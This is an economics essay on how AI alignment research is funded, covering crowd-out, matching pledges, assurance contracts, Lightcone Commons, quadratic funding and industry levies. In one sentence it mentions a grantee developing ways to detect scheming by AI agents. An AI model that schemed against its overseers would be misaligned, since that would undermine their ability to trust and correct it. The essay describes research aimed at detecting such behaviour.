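
The United States government also began its funding with a philanthropic partner. In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, worth about $20 million, with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors. The programme paid for university research on keeping machine-learning systems safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen. The first awards, made late that year, totalled $10.9 million.

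In 2026 the foundation is running AI Forge with the defence research agency DARPA, and they are working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. Manifund's description of the programme mentions no philanthropic partner. Universities had until November 6 to submit abstracts for the programme's second round of one-year awards.

Supporters of philanthropy would predict this sequence. Donors share the cost of a first programme, the agency learns how to run one, and a few years later it pays for a successor from public money. But the agencies might have created AI Forge without the earlier partnership, because AI had become much more capable in the meantime and DARPA has its own reasons to want AI systems that soldiers can rely on. The sequence does at least count against the strongest form of the worry, that governments won't fund this research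 as long as philanthropists do, since AI Forge was accepting proposals in the same year that philanthropic giving was on course to triple.

### How to measure crowd-out in alignment

No published study appears to measure crowd-out in alignment funding. The closest evidence comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025 with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. After Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026, Tallinn still provided $34.1 million, so he evidently did not cut back to make room for Moskovitz. But Tallinn might have given more in 2026 without Moskovitz, and Moskovitz might otherwise have made the same contribution through Coefficient.

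The National Lottery study could serve as a model for a better study of alignment funding. The Alignment Project assessed every application, so researchers could compare teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed one, and track both groups' income from governments, charities and labs for five years. If the winners later raised more from other sources than the teams that missed out, the grants attracted money, and if they raised less, the grants displaced some. One round is too small for this comparison, because the project turned down only 41 of its shortlisted proposals and few of those can have been narrow misses. Researchers would need to combine several rounds, preferably from several funders.

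Such a study would measure effects on individual teams, but money that moves from one team to another doesn't change the field's total. To measure the effect on the whole field, a large donor could list 40 research topics it would be equally willing to support, choose 20 by lottery, and fund them generously for three years. Researchers would then record how much governments spend on each topic and how many people the labs assign to it. Compared with their work on the other 20 topics, the labs' work on the chosen ones should shrink if they treat outside research as a replacement for their own, and grow if they need their own staff to use outside results.

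Labs might move people from the chosen topics to the others, which would exaggerate crowd-out in the comparison. So researchers would also need audited figures for each lab's total alignment spending. The donor would give up some freedom to choose topics but would learn how much each dollar adds. A donor would have to give $46 million to add $1 million to alignment research at the basic model's 98 percent crowd-out, but $1.3 million at 24 percent.

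## Matching grants

A donor who worries about crowd-out can make a gift conditional by offering a match, which adds a fixed sum for every dollar that others give. Anyone who gives less then also reduces the donor's contribution. In theory, this makes a match far more effective than an ordinary gift of the same size. Experiments with small donors only partly support this, and many matching offers are less conditional than they appear.

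### How a match changes the incentive

Epperson and Reif, in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, a 2019 review of the experiments, define the price of giving as what a donor must pay for the recipient to get one more dollar. If a third party adds *m* dollars for each dollar given,

price = 1 / (1 + *m*).

A one-for-one match lowers the price to 50 cents, and a three-for-one match lowers it to 25 cents.

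Suppose an outsider offers the five labs a one-for-one match. Each lab's dollar now buys two dollars of research. But with twice as much research under way, another dollar of it is worth half as much to the lab. The two effects cancel, so each lab still gives 2.17. The labs give 10.9 together and the outsider matches it, bringing the total to 21.7.

The same 10.9 given unconditionally would bring the total only to 11.1, because the labs would cut almost all of their own research. Each dollar a lab cuts reduces total research spending by one dollar after an unconditional gift, but by two dollars under the match. In this example, the match raises the total by keeping the labs from cutting their existing spending, not by getting them to spend more.

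| Outsider's offer | Cost to outsider | Each lab gives | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.17 | 10.9 |
| Unconditional gift | 10.9 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| One-for-one match | 10.9 | 2.17 | 21.7 |
| One-for-one match on the labs' combined giving above 10.9 | 5.3 | 3.24 | 21.5 |
| Match of 3.6 for one | 39.1 | 2.17 | 50.0 |

The last row reaches the optimum for 39, whereas an unconditional gift would have to cover the whole 50.

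If a funder matches only the increase in the labs' total spending on alignment research, the match costs half as much as an ordinary one-for-one match and achieves nearly the same result. But the funder has to know the previous total, which labs don't publish. Labs that expected the offer could also cut their research beforehand to lower the baseline.

Labs could also promise to match one another's contributions. Joel Guttman showed in "Understanding Collective Action: Matching Behavior" (1978) that such promises can lead a group to the efficient amount. If each of the five labs promised to add a dollar for every dollar any other lab gave, each would pay 10 and the total would be 50, with no outside money. Like any agreement among the labs, the promises would have to be binding.

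### When a match loses its advantage

These results depend on how quickly the value of another dollar of research falls as the total grows. If doubling the total cut that value to a quarter rather than a half, the labs would respond to a one-for-one match by giving 7.7 between them instead of 10.9, and the total including the match would be 15.4. If doubling the total cut the value by only about 30 percent, the labs would give 20.9 and the total would be 41.7.

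A match's advantage over a gift also shrinks if labs profit from their own research. In the earlier version with a private return, the labs spend 36.1 unaided. A one-for-one match would raise the total to 72.2, and an unconditional gift of the same size would raise it to 67. So a match is most useful for research that brings labs little private return, such as work on deception. Epperson and Reif point out that donors who give purely for the warm glow would give the same amount with or without a match. In that case, a match would add no more than a gift.

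Above all, the outsider must withhold the money if the labs don't give. If the labs expect the 10.9 to arrive whatever they do, they will treat it as a gift, and the total will be 11.1. An outsider who cares about alignment will find it hard to keep the threat credible, because the less the labs spend, the more another dollar of research is worth, and the more the outsider will want to pay for it anyway.

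### Experiments with small donors

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment in which an American civil liberties group wrote to 50,083 past donors, leaving out only those who had given more than $1,000 or asked to come off the mailing list. A randomly chosen two-thirds of the letters offered to match each dollar given with one, two or three dollars. The offer raised the share of people who gave by 22 percent, from a base of about 1.8 percent, and the average amount given per letter, not counting the match, by 19 percent.

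The higher rates worked no better than one for one. If letters without a match brought in $100,000, letters offering a match would bring in about $119,000. At one for one, the matcher would pay $119,000 to attract the extra $19,000, or 16 cents in new donations per matching dollar. At three for one, the matcher would pay $357,000 for the same increase, or 5 cents per matching dollar.

This fits the theory poorly, because if people were responding to the price, 25 cents should have had a different effect from 50 cents. Perhaps the offer worked because people took it as a sign that somebody took the appeal seriously enough to put up a large sum. The match raised gifts by 55 percent in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect elsewhere, though the price was the same everywhere.

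If news of a large donor increases giving, an unconditional gift should work too. Daniel Rondeau and John List compared matching gifts with unconditional ones in "Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity" (2008), using 3,000 letters to Sierra Club supporters. They concluded that announcing a gift already made (a challenge gift) increased donations but that a one-for-one match did not. According to Karlan and List, an earlier version of the study had found that both did better than a plain letter, but the estimates were imprecise.

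Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found a clearer difference in "Matched Fundraising" (2011). They sent letters to about 14,000 people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera, asking for donations to a youth project. Among those who gave, the average gift was €74 after a plain letter and €132 after a letter announcing that a donor had already given €60,000. The average was €101 when that donor instead offered to add 50 cents per euro, and €92 when the donor offered a one-for-one match. If the opera could keep the €60,000 in any case, it did best to announce the gift without using it as a match.

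In the five-lab model, the announced gift should have been the worst option, but that model assumes everyone already knows what the good is worth. The opera-goers had probably never heard of the project, so a large gift was evidence of its quality. People may also have reduced their own gifts because the match made up the difference.

Epperson and Reif's review is more favourable to matching, at least when the alternative is a plain letter. In most of the field experiments they compare on this basis, a match increased people's own donations, in one case by 50 percent. But because a plain letter mentions no large donor, this comparison can't separate the effect of the lower price of giving from the effect of learning that someone else is giving. In the laboratory, where subjects usually split money between themselves and a charity, one-for-one matches raised what the charity received by 113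 to 134 percent. The match alone would have raised it by 100 percent, so subjects gave only slightly more of their own money.

Other trials were less encouraging. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) tested one-for-one and one-for-three matches in mailings to nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that either had an effect. The smaller match reduced giving when the letter also suggested a gift of $75.

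Some of the money raised by a match may also come out of later gifts. In *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, Meier studied matches of 25 and 50 percent offered to students in Zurich. The higher rate made students more likely to donate at the time, but Karlan and List report that students who had received a match later gave less than those who had not.

### Matches that move no money

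A match can fail because the matcher would have given the money anyway. Other donors then believe their dollar brings in a second one, when the charity would have received that second dollar regardless. The matchers in Karlan and List's experiment had agreed to pay only if others gave, but people reading the letter had no way to check. A match can also fail because the other donor would have given anyway, in which case the matcher's condition raises no extra money.

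A less obvious problem arises when both sides already fund the same field. Even if the match is truly conditional, the matcher's money may come from a better project in that field. Coefficient Giving's bar for a grant is about 2,000 on the scale described earlier, which measures good done per dollar. Suppose an AI safety project scores 1,200 and another funder offers to match Coefficient one for one. Coefficient's dollar now seems to achieve 2,400, which clears the bar. But suppose that without Coefficient's grant, the matcher would have spent its dollar on another AI safety project that scores 2,000. Subtracting that 2,000 leaves a net gain of 400 from Coefficient's dollar, well below the bar.

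This matters a good deal for alignment because most of the money comes from a few donors committed to the cause. Labs can guess that such a donor will spend the money on the field even if they contribute nothing themselves. A philanthropist who would otherwise give to global health could more credibly threaten to withhold the match.

### Matching pledges in AI safety

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs the largest regular matching scheme in the field. The scheme began with the 2025 round, when about $9.7 million, more than a quarter of the money recommended, was conditional on outside donations, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This included $1.39 million of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SFF's 2026 grant list includes about $9 million in matching pledges, all apparently from Jaan Tallinn.

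The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lets applicants choose their own matching rate, for example 25 cents or four dollars for each dollar they raise. A lower rate makes the pledge harder to claim in full, but the fund gives the application more weight because each dollar it grants should attract more from outside. Gifts from the round's own funders don't count, so a gift from Dustin Moskovitz, the fund's other donor, can't trigger a match from Tallinn.

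The rules are much looser about whether a donation is new. A gift counts even if the donor promised it before the fund announced the pledge, or gave without knowing about the pledge. An organisation that already expects $100,000 from a foundation can therefore use it to claim a $100,000 match without raising anything extra. Money that arrives before the announcement doesn't count, so donors also have a reason to delay planned gifts.

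A stricter rule would be hard to enforce, since nobody can prove what a donor would have done without the match. Besides raising more money, the fund wants grantees to depend on more donors, and it wants to defer partly to those donors on how much each group should get. If outside donors know a group's work well, Tallinn can learn something useful from their gifts even when the match did not cause them.

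The condition can matter a lot to a small group. Modeling Cooperation, which studies competition in AI development, told readers that the fund would match donations one for one up to $26,000, but only if the group raised at least $10,000. The full match would pay for its team for seven months.

The fund could test whether its matching pledges bring in more outside donations than ordinary grants would. It made pledges to 29 organisations in 2025 and 39 in 2026. In the next round, it could use a lottery to give half of the recipients ordinary grants of the same size instead, then compare the two groups' outside donations. The test would probably take several rounds, because the organisations differ so much in size.

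Tallinn has also offered to match other funders' contributions to the fund's prize for inspections between labs. He will give at least $5 million, plus up to another $5 million at a rate of 1:2 with other funders. The advertised maximum of $20 million implies that he adds one dollar for every two from others. If others gave $4 million, he would add $2 million to his initial $5 million, and the prize would be $11 million.

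The first $5 million resembles the announced gift in the opera experiment. The second $5 million is a match, which lowers the price for other funders to 67 cents per dollar of funding. On Huck and Rasul's evidence, the unconditional gift may do more than the match to attract them. A funder deciding whether to join should still ask where Tallinn's matching money would otherwise go. If it would go to other safety work, the match affects which work Tallinn funds more than how much he gives.

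### Would foundations, labs and governments respond?

The donors in these experiments were very different from the funders of alignment research. In Karlan and List's sample, donors' largest past gifts to the group averaged $59. A foundation with professional staff is more likely to work out what a match is worth, so it may respond more strongly to the price. It should also be less swayed by the announcement of a large gift, since it can investigate a project itself. A genuine match might therefore work better on foundations than on small donors, and a false match might work less well on them, but no experiment has shown this.

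The same doubt applies to how the subsidy is presented. A 50 percent rebate and a one-for-one match put the same price on giving, as Eckel and Grossman (2003) explain in *Rebate versus matching*. Yet Epperson and Reif note that laboratory studies usually find that rebates raise considerably less for charity than matches do. A company's finance department would presumably notice that the two are equivalent, so a government choosing between tax relief and a match for labs should not expect the same gap.

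Governments often subsidise company research by paying part of the cost. GAIN (2026), a US Department of Energy programme for nuclear technology, pays national laboratories to help companies solve technical problems. Each company must cover at least 20 percent of the cost, so the government adds up to four dollars for every dollar from the company. A similar offer for alignment would cut an AI lab's cost to as little as 20 cents per dollar of research, and could require the lab to publish the results.

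But GAIN lets companies contribute in kind. A lab with the same option could count the time of researchers who were already doing the work. The government would then pay for research the lab would have done anyway. A match in computing power may also be better than cash for a company like Anthropic, which has plenty of money but not enough chips.

Governments can also match one another, and they can make the condition credible by writing it into law. A 2003 American law limited the country's share of contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to 33 percent. In effect, the United States would give one dollar for every two from everyone else, the same rate as Tallinn's. In 2004 it held back part of its money because other donors had not given enough. Officials who wanted to pay in full could not simply drop the condition, as a committed philanthropist can.

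## Assurance contracts and cost-sharing among funders

A match depends on one outside donor who is willing to withhold the money if nobody else gives. Contributors can also make their gifts conditional on one another's. In an assurance contract, each pledges a sum that the organiser collects only if total pledges reach a set threshold. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way.

### The basic contract

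Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 6 to each of five labs. It is worth 30 to them together, but no lab would pay for it alone. An organiser asks each lab to pledge 4 and promises to return the pledges unless all five sign. If they do, each lab pays 4 for something worth 6 and gains 2. No lab can free-ride, because the project fails without its pledge.

Yet the labs might all refuse to pledge. A lab that expects the others to refuse gains nothing by pledging, so "nobody pledges" is also an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because a failed pledge costs the lab nothing either. But a real pledge takes up lawyers' and directors' time, and if that costs even 0.1, a lab that expects failure is better off staying out.

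The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in "The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts" (1998). The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if the project fails. With a bonus of 0.5, a lab's choice looks like this:

| Other labs that pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0 |
| Three or fewer | 0.5 | 0 |

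Pledging is now what economists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for each lab whatever the others do. All five labs therefore pledge, the project goes ahead and the organiser never pays the bonus. The organiser could also profit by asking each lab for 4.2 and keeping the extra 1.

However, the organiser takes a risk. If the project is worth only 3 to one lab, that lab will refuse to pay 4, and the organiser will owe the other four a total of 2. A very generous bonus creates a different problem. If the bonus were 3 per lab, four labs would collect 12 if the contract failed, which is more than the 10 that all five would gain if it succeeded, so the four could pay the fifth to refuse.

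### When the project needs only four pledges

Requiring every lab to sign gives each of them a veto. If each lab independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, all five will agree only 59 percent of the time, but at least four will agree 92 percent of the time. An organiser might therefore ask for pledges of 5 and go ahead with any four. (If all five sign, all five pay, and the organiser keeps the surplus.)

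| Other labs that pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 6 |
| Three | 1 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 0.5 | 0 |

Free-riding has returned, because a lab that expects the other four to pledge does better by refusing. The labs could agree that four of them will pay, but each would want to be the fifth. If they can't agree on who that is, and each pledges with the same probability, that probability is 59 percent in equilibrium, and the project goes ahead only 32 percent of the time. The bonus still helps, since without it the project would go ahead 13 percent of the time.

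Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman had reached a more optimistic result without bonuses in "Provision of Public Goods" (1989). In their game, contributors choose how much to pledge and get their money back if the total is too small. In the example, any set of pledges that adds up to 20 is an equilibrium as long as no lab pays more than 6. Two labs might pay 6 each while the others pay 4, 2 and 2. They proved that the project goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs, provided that contributors avoid any pledge that can never serve them better than another and allow for a small chance that others will act by mistake. These conditions rule out the equilibrium in which nobody pledges.

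The proof also requires every contributor to know what the project is worth to the others. Labs don't know this, and each has a reason to understate what the project is worth to it, in the hope of paying 2 instead of 6. If several do so at once, the pledges will fall short. For the proof to hold, the project must also be all-or-nothing or come in a few distinct steps.

### Experiments and crowdfunding

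Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in "Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding" (2021). People in a laboratory could contribute to a joint project at any time before a deadline, and in some versions they received a bonus if the project failed. Bonuses could raise the success rate by 50 percent or more, for example from 40 percent to at least 60 percent. Offering bonuses only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less. The economists calculated that bonuses could pay for themselves, even after counting the campaigns that failed.

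Early pledges probably matter because people wait to see whether a project has a chance. Ethan Mollick's "The Dynamics of Crowdfunding" (2014), a study of about 48,500 Kickstarter projects, is consistent with this. Nearly half the projects reached their goal, usually by a small margin. The rest raised about 10 percent of their goal on average, and only 3 percent of them raised half of it. But unpopular projects would raise little even if nobody waited for others to pledge, and some founders may have closed a small gap with their own money. Most Kickstarter backers are also buying a product, so these campaigns are weak evidence of whether people would pay for a pure public good.

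Refund bonuses have a much shorter record outside the laboratory. A bonus that would sway a student would hardly matter to a company that stands to gain millions from a project, so an organiser would need a far larger reserve to offer AI labs the same incentive.

### Which alignment projects suit a threshold

Douglas Cumming, Gaël Leboeuf and Armin Schwienbacher compared two kinds of campaign on the site Indiegogo in "Crowdfunding Models" (2020). Founders could either keep whatever they raised or choose an all-or-nothing model, in which they returned the money if they missed their goal. They tended to choose all-or-nothing for large projects that they could not scale down.

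Most alignment research can be scaled down. A programme planned for 50 researchers can start with 40 and still produce something. An organiser could set the threshold at the full cost, but contributors would doubt that the organiser would enforce it. If a programme costing 50 received pledges of 40, enforcing the threshold would mean giving up the useful research that 40 could fund. A lab that expects the organiser to go ahead anyway can keep its 10 and still benefit from the research the others fund.

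A computing cluster is a better fit, because if researchers need a certain number of connected chips to train the models they want to study, half that number may be nearly useless to them. A new institute also has a minimum budget, since it needs a director, a core team and somewhere to work. Beyond that it can grow gradually, so a threshold suits its founding budget better than its later growth. Coefficient Giving divided its grant to Resolution in roughly this way.

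### Why every donor wants to pay last

Large philanthropists often support the same organisations, so they have a version of the labs' problem. Each donor wants to give last, as Lightcone Commons, a platform for philanthropists, explains on its website. If others pay first for the projects everyone likes, the last donor has more left for projects nobody else would fund. Investors have the opposite incentive, because putting money into a promising company early buys a larger stake.

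In 2014 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, described a "giver's dilemma". If two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, each does best to keep quiet and let the other fill it. While they wait, the charity can't hire. Donors who go first may come to feel they are paying more than their share and give less over time.

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to deal with this problem and to help donors find good projects. It adapts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators state how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at every level of funding, and an algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns recommending money for whatever they value most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Funders can simulate where their money would go if they trusted one evaluator more than another.

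On the new platform, each evaluator ranks projects in the order they should receive money. Funders can rank projects themselves, divide their money among evaluators, or do both. Evaluators no longer have to look at every application. That appeals to Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants for both the fund and the platform. He writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he faced over 200 applications in the fund's 2026 round and thought the process was breaking down.

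When several funders in Lightcone Commons want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Nothing is binding until all of them have approved their final allocations, and anyone can leave before then. This resembles an assurance contract, except that Habryka can remove a funder who holds up the round and let the others continue. After approval, funders have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars anyone who doesn't from all later rounds.

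The platform also makes it less costly to fund a project before others do. Some funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports that project, the first $10,000 of the new money refills the budget. The project doesn't have to wait for the round, and the early funder can recover the money from the group.

### The first round and Tallinn's condition

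Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By November the forecast was about $45 million, and the funders had decided on the grants. According to Manifund, the grants included $275,000 for Manifold Markets, which runs a site for betting on future events. Funders normally pay fees of 5 percent on top of their grants, of which 2 percent goes to evaluators. On $45 million, the full fee would be $2.25 million, though some funders pay less.

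At the launch, Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders also provided $10 million. Unlike a dollar-for-dollar match, the offer was all or nothing, so if the others had given $9 million, the round would have received nothing from Tallinn.

The condition gave most funders little reason to give more. The others had already tentatively committed about $14.3 million when Habryka announced the round. Only Dustin Moskovitz, who was expected to give about $5 million, could by himself have brought the total below the $10 million needed for Tallinn's money by leaving. A threshold of $14 million would have given more funders a reason to stay, but one departure could then more easily have cost the round $10 million.

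The condition also can't be why the total later grew so much, because once the others had reached $10 million, further gifts brought in nothing more from Tallinn. And if the others had fallen short, Tallinn would probably have given much of the money to similar projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Does it pay to hide interest in a project?

Suppose funder A is giving $3 million in a round and funder B is giving $1 million. A would support a certain project up to $100,000, and B up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The table shows what happens if either funder pretends not to be interested.

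| A | B | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Hides | Honest | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Honest | Hides | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Hides | Hides | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A gains by hiding if B is honest. The project still gets $150,000, and A has $75,000 more for other things. B may also gain by hiding, although the project would then lose $50,000 that B wanted it to have. If they both hide, a project they both like gets nothing.

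Hiding is therefore risky unless A knows what B will do. Suppose A thinks the first $100,000 does twice as much good as it would in A's next-best option. If A hides, it loses a net benefit equivalent to $100,000 if B has no interest, and gains $75,000 if B pays. A should then hide only if it is more than 57 percent sure that B will pay.

Because funders can simulate the split before they commit, A could be almost certain how it will turn out. But the same openness makes a sudden loss of interest easy to notice. If A changes its allocation at the end, B can respond by cutting its own support until A returns. Mowshowitz acknowledges that people can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious. This check works best against a funder who has already praised the project, since one who never mentioned it is hard to catch.

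A funder can also lower its share without hiding anything, by making some of its grants outside the platform. If A makes $2 million of its grants that way, it counts as giving only $1 million in the round. A and B then split the first $100,000 equally, so A pays $50,000 instead of $75,000. Funders with unusual tastes have the strongest reason to do this, because nobody would have shared the cost of their favourite projects. Counting each funder's total giving for the year would remove the incentive, but the platform would have to verify grants it had not handled.

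These temptations may matter less in practice than in theory. The funders know one another, and the platform now aims to hold a round every month, so a reputation for leaving others to pay could hurt a funder in later rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also discouraged gaming by excluding people who attempt it, according to Mowshowitz. Personal trust will be harder to rely on if many newly rich donors join.

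### Quadratic funding

Lightcone Commons divides a bill among people who already want to pay. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to raise the total as well, in "A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods" (2019). An outside sponsor tops up the contributions *c* so that a project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If five labs give 1 each, the project receives 25, of which the sponsor pays 20. If one lab gives 5 and the others give nothing, the project receives only 5. The formula gives more to projects with broad support because free-riding is worst when a project benefits many contributors.

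In the original five-lab example, where research has no threshold, each lab would still give 2.17. The total would rise from 10.9 to 54.3, which satisfies Samuelson's condition once we count the sponsor's money, but the sponsor would have to pay 43.5 of it. Donors could also cheat easily. A lab that splits a gift of 5 among five apparently independent donors raises the project's total from 5 to 25. Private agreements among a handful of labs or philanthropists to support each other's favourite projects would be just as damaging.

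### Could labs sign a contract with one another?

An assurance contract needs no sponsor, so in principle the labs could reach the optimum themselves. In the original example, each lab would promise to spend 10 on alignment research if all five signed. Every lab would prefer this to the voluntary equilibrium, and the deal would be off if any of them refused.

Getting labs to sign the contract is easier than getting them to comply, because a lab would still gain by secretly spending nothing once the contract was in force. A fine of about 7.7 would remove this incentive if auditors always caught the lab. If they caught it half the time, the fine would have to be about 15, which is more than the promised spending.

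Labs could avoid the problem by paying in advance. A bank would hold the money and release it to a joint research fund only once all five payments had arrived. The fund's grants would also be easy to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for example, lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, which was developing ways to detect scheming by AI agents.

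But a lab could pay 10 into the fund and cut its own research spending. In the example it has only 2.17 to cut, so the total still reaches 50. A real lab with a large alignment team could cut the full 10. The contract would also need to set a minimum for internal spending, and somebody would have to verify that labs met it.

An accounting firm could check salaries and computing bills, but it could not easily tell whether a team that trains a model to follow instructions is doing alignment research or improving a product. Researchers from a rival lab could tell, but they might learn secrets. One possible model is the inspections that the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants to encourage with its prize, in which other labs would assist an independent supervisor. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could also do the job. UK AISI already judges alignment proposals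 for a fund that several labs support, but checking how those labs spend their own money would be a new and more intrusive role.

A shared computing cluster for alignment experiments would be a more practical first contract than a promise about whole budgets. It has a natural threshold, each lab's payment would be easy to confirm, and usage records could help show whether the chips were running the agreed experiments. Competition law is also less likely to obstruct joint research than to obstruct an agreement to slow down. If the contract required $50 million from each of five labs, a philanthropist could promise every lab that signed a $1 million bonus if the deal failed. Failure would mean that at least one lab had refused, so the philanthropist would risk at most $4 million to help raise $250 million.

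## Levies and other compulsory funding

A contract among labs fails if one of them refuses to sign. A government can avoid this problem by imposing a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry to fund a stated purpose, so that no lab can leave the others to pay. But research funded by the levy may replace research that the labs were already funding, and somebody has to decide how to spend the money.

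### How large a levy has to be

As the neutrality theorem predicts, a small levy does not raise total funding in the original five-lab example, because each lab cuts its own giving by the same amount. The total rises only when the levy on each lab exceeds the 2.17 that it gave voluntarily before.

| Levy per lab | Each lab still gives | Total research | Labs' position compared with no levy |
|---|---|---|---|
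| 0 | 2.17 | 10.9 | – |
| 1 | 1.17 | 10.9 | Same |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | Better |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | Best |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | Better |
| 30 | 0 | 150 | Worse |

A levy of 10 reaches the optimum of 50, but any levy between 2.17 and about 25.6 leaves the labs better off than no levy would, so even twice the ideal rate would be an improvement. The example leaves out the benefit to the public, and counting it would favour a higher levy.

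The threshold disappears if labs also profit from their own research. In that version of the example, a levy of 1 raises the total from 36.1 to 39.5, so about 3.4 of the 5 collected is additional. A small levy can also work where labs now do almost no research, since they have almost nothing to cut. It is most likely to fail on topics where labs already fund much research that everyone can use.

### Britain's gambling levy

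Britain replaced voluntary gifts from the gambling industry with a levy in April 2025. Licences had already required companies to contribute each year to research, education or treatment, but a company could give next to nothing. Between April and June 2024, one firm gave £7 and a bookmaker gave £10 to GambleAware, the main charity distributing the money, according to SBC News' *GambleAware unveils first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024).

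The voluntary system depended on four large operators. In 2020 they promised to raise their contributions over four years from 0.25 to 1 percent of gross gambling yield, which is what operators keep after paying out winnings. In 2023/24, the last year of that promise, they gave £46.6 million of the £49.5 million that GambleAware received in voluntary donations. The next year, donations were only £27.4 million, even including money from regulatory settlements, according to GambleAware's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The operators may have seen no reason to continue once they had kept their promise, or they may have cut back because a levy was coming.

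The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists rates of 1.1 percent of yield for online operators, 0.5 percent for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1 or 0.2 percent for most others. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, about £70 million more than GambleAware received in voluntary donations in 2023/24. So roughly the first £50 million replaced donations, as in the five-lab example. The levy also replaced donations to other charities. Industry donations to GamCare, which supports people harmed by gambling, fell from £7.5 million to £4.2 million, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks 16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026).

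Research gained proportionately more than treatment or prevention did. In 2024/25, GambleAware spent £3.8 million out of almost £49 million on research. A fifth of the levy's proceeds is now set aside for research, and most of that goes to UKRI, the government's main research funder. UKRI has £20 million to £25 million a year for gambling research until 2030, at least five times what GambleAware spent. UKRI also chooses the projects, which GambleAware used to commission.

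It is too early to estimate the return. UKRI puts the cost of harmful gambling at about £1.4 billion a year, so research costing £20 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by about 1.4 percent.

The change was hard on existing organisations. GambleAware closed in March 2026, and GamCare built up its reserves because it didn't know how much it would receive. If an AI levy caused donors to withdraw before the new fund made its first grants, research groups could lose staff even though total funding was about to rise.

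### Gas research before and after its surcharge

The American gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute in 1976, during a gas shortage, after the federal energy regulator encouraged it to do so. From 1978 to 1992, interstate pipelines added the same charge to every unit of gas they carried and passed the money to the institute, so customers paid for the research through their bills. The institute chose the projects and hired laboratories and universities to carry them out, and the regulator approved its programme in advance.

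The Gas Research Institute's funds peaked at more than $212 million in 1994, according to the *Annual Report 2015* (2018) of its successor, the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). The institute's budget request for 1995, published in the Federal Register as *Gas Research Institute; Annual Application* (1994), implies a slightly lower authorised budget for 1994, about $202 million.

By then competition had begun to undermine the surcharge. From the late 1980s customers could demand discounts, but each pipeline still owed the institute a fixed amount. Two pipelines left the institute, complaining that their shareholders were covering the difference. To stop others following, the regulator let pipelines drop the surcharge when they gave discounts, which made the payments partly voluntary.

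Funding then became narrower and less stable, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) acknowledged in *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997). William Hogan, a professor on the institute's board, told FERC that this was a classic free-rider problem. FERC proposed a compulsory charge for research with widely shared benefits and voluntary funding for the rest. Instead, pipelines, producers, utilities and consumer groups agreed in 1998 to phase the surcharge out by the end of 2004.

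According to Edelstein's *History of U.S. Natural Gas R&D* (2017), the surcharge brought in $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004 and nothing after that. By 2000, a voluntary scheme for utilities had attracted eight states and about $5 million. By 2017, 30 states had approved research funding, and GTI was receiving about $15 million a year from it, 93 percent less than the 1994 peak even before adjusting for inflation.

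Free-riding probably explains only part of this fall. The shortages that had prompted the programme were over, and some of the states' money went to other research groups. Still, the opt-in scheme never came close to replacing the surcharge, although it cost each customer very little. When GTI asked in 2004 for a new charge to raise $48 million a year, the gas utilities' association put the cost at 67 cents per household per year (Lorenzetti, 2004, *GTI debates*). FERC rejected the request because GTI had inherited the 1998 agreement (*Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program*, 2004), so it never ruled on whether the research was worth the money.

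The loss of compulsory funding also changed GTI's priorities. Oil & Gas Journal's *Newly combined GTI coping with US natural gas industry R&D challenges* describes GTI turning towards services for paying clients before the surcharge had ended. An alignment group that lost its public funding might similarly start selling tests to labs.

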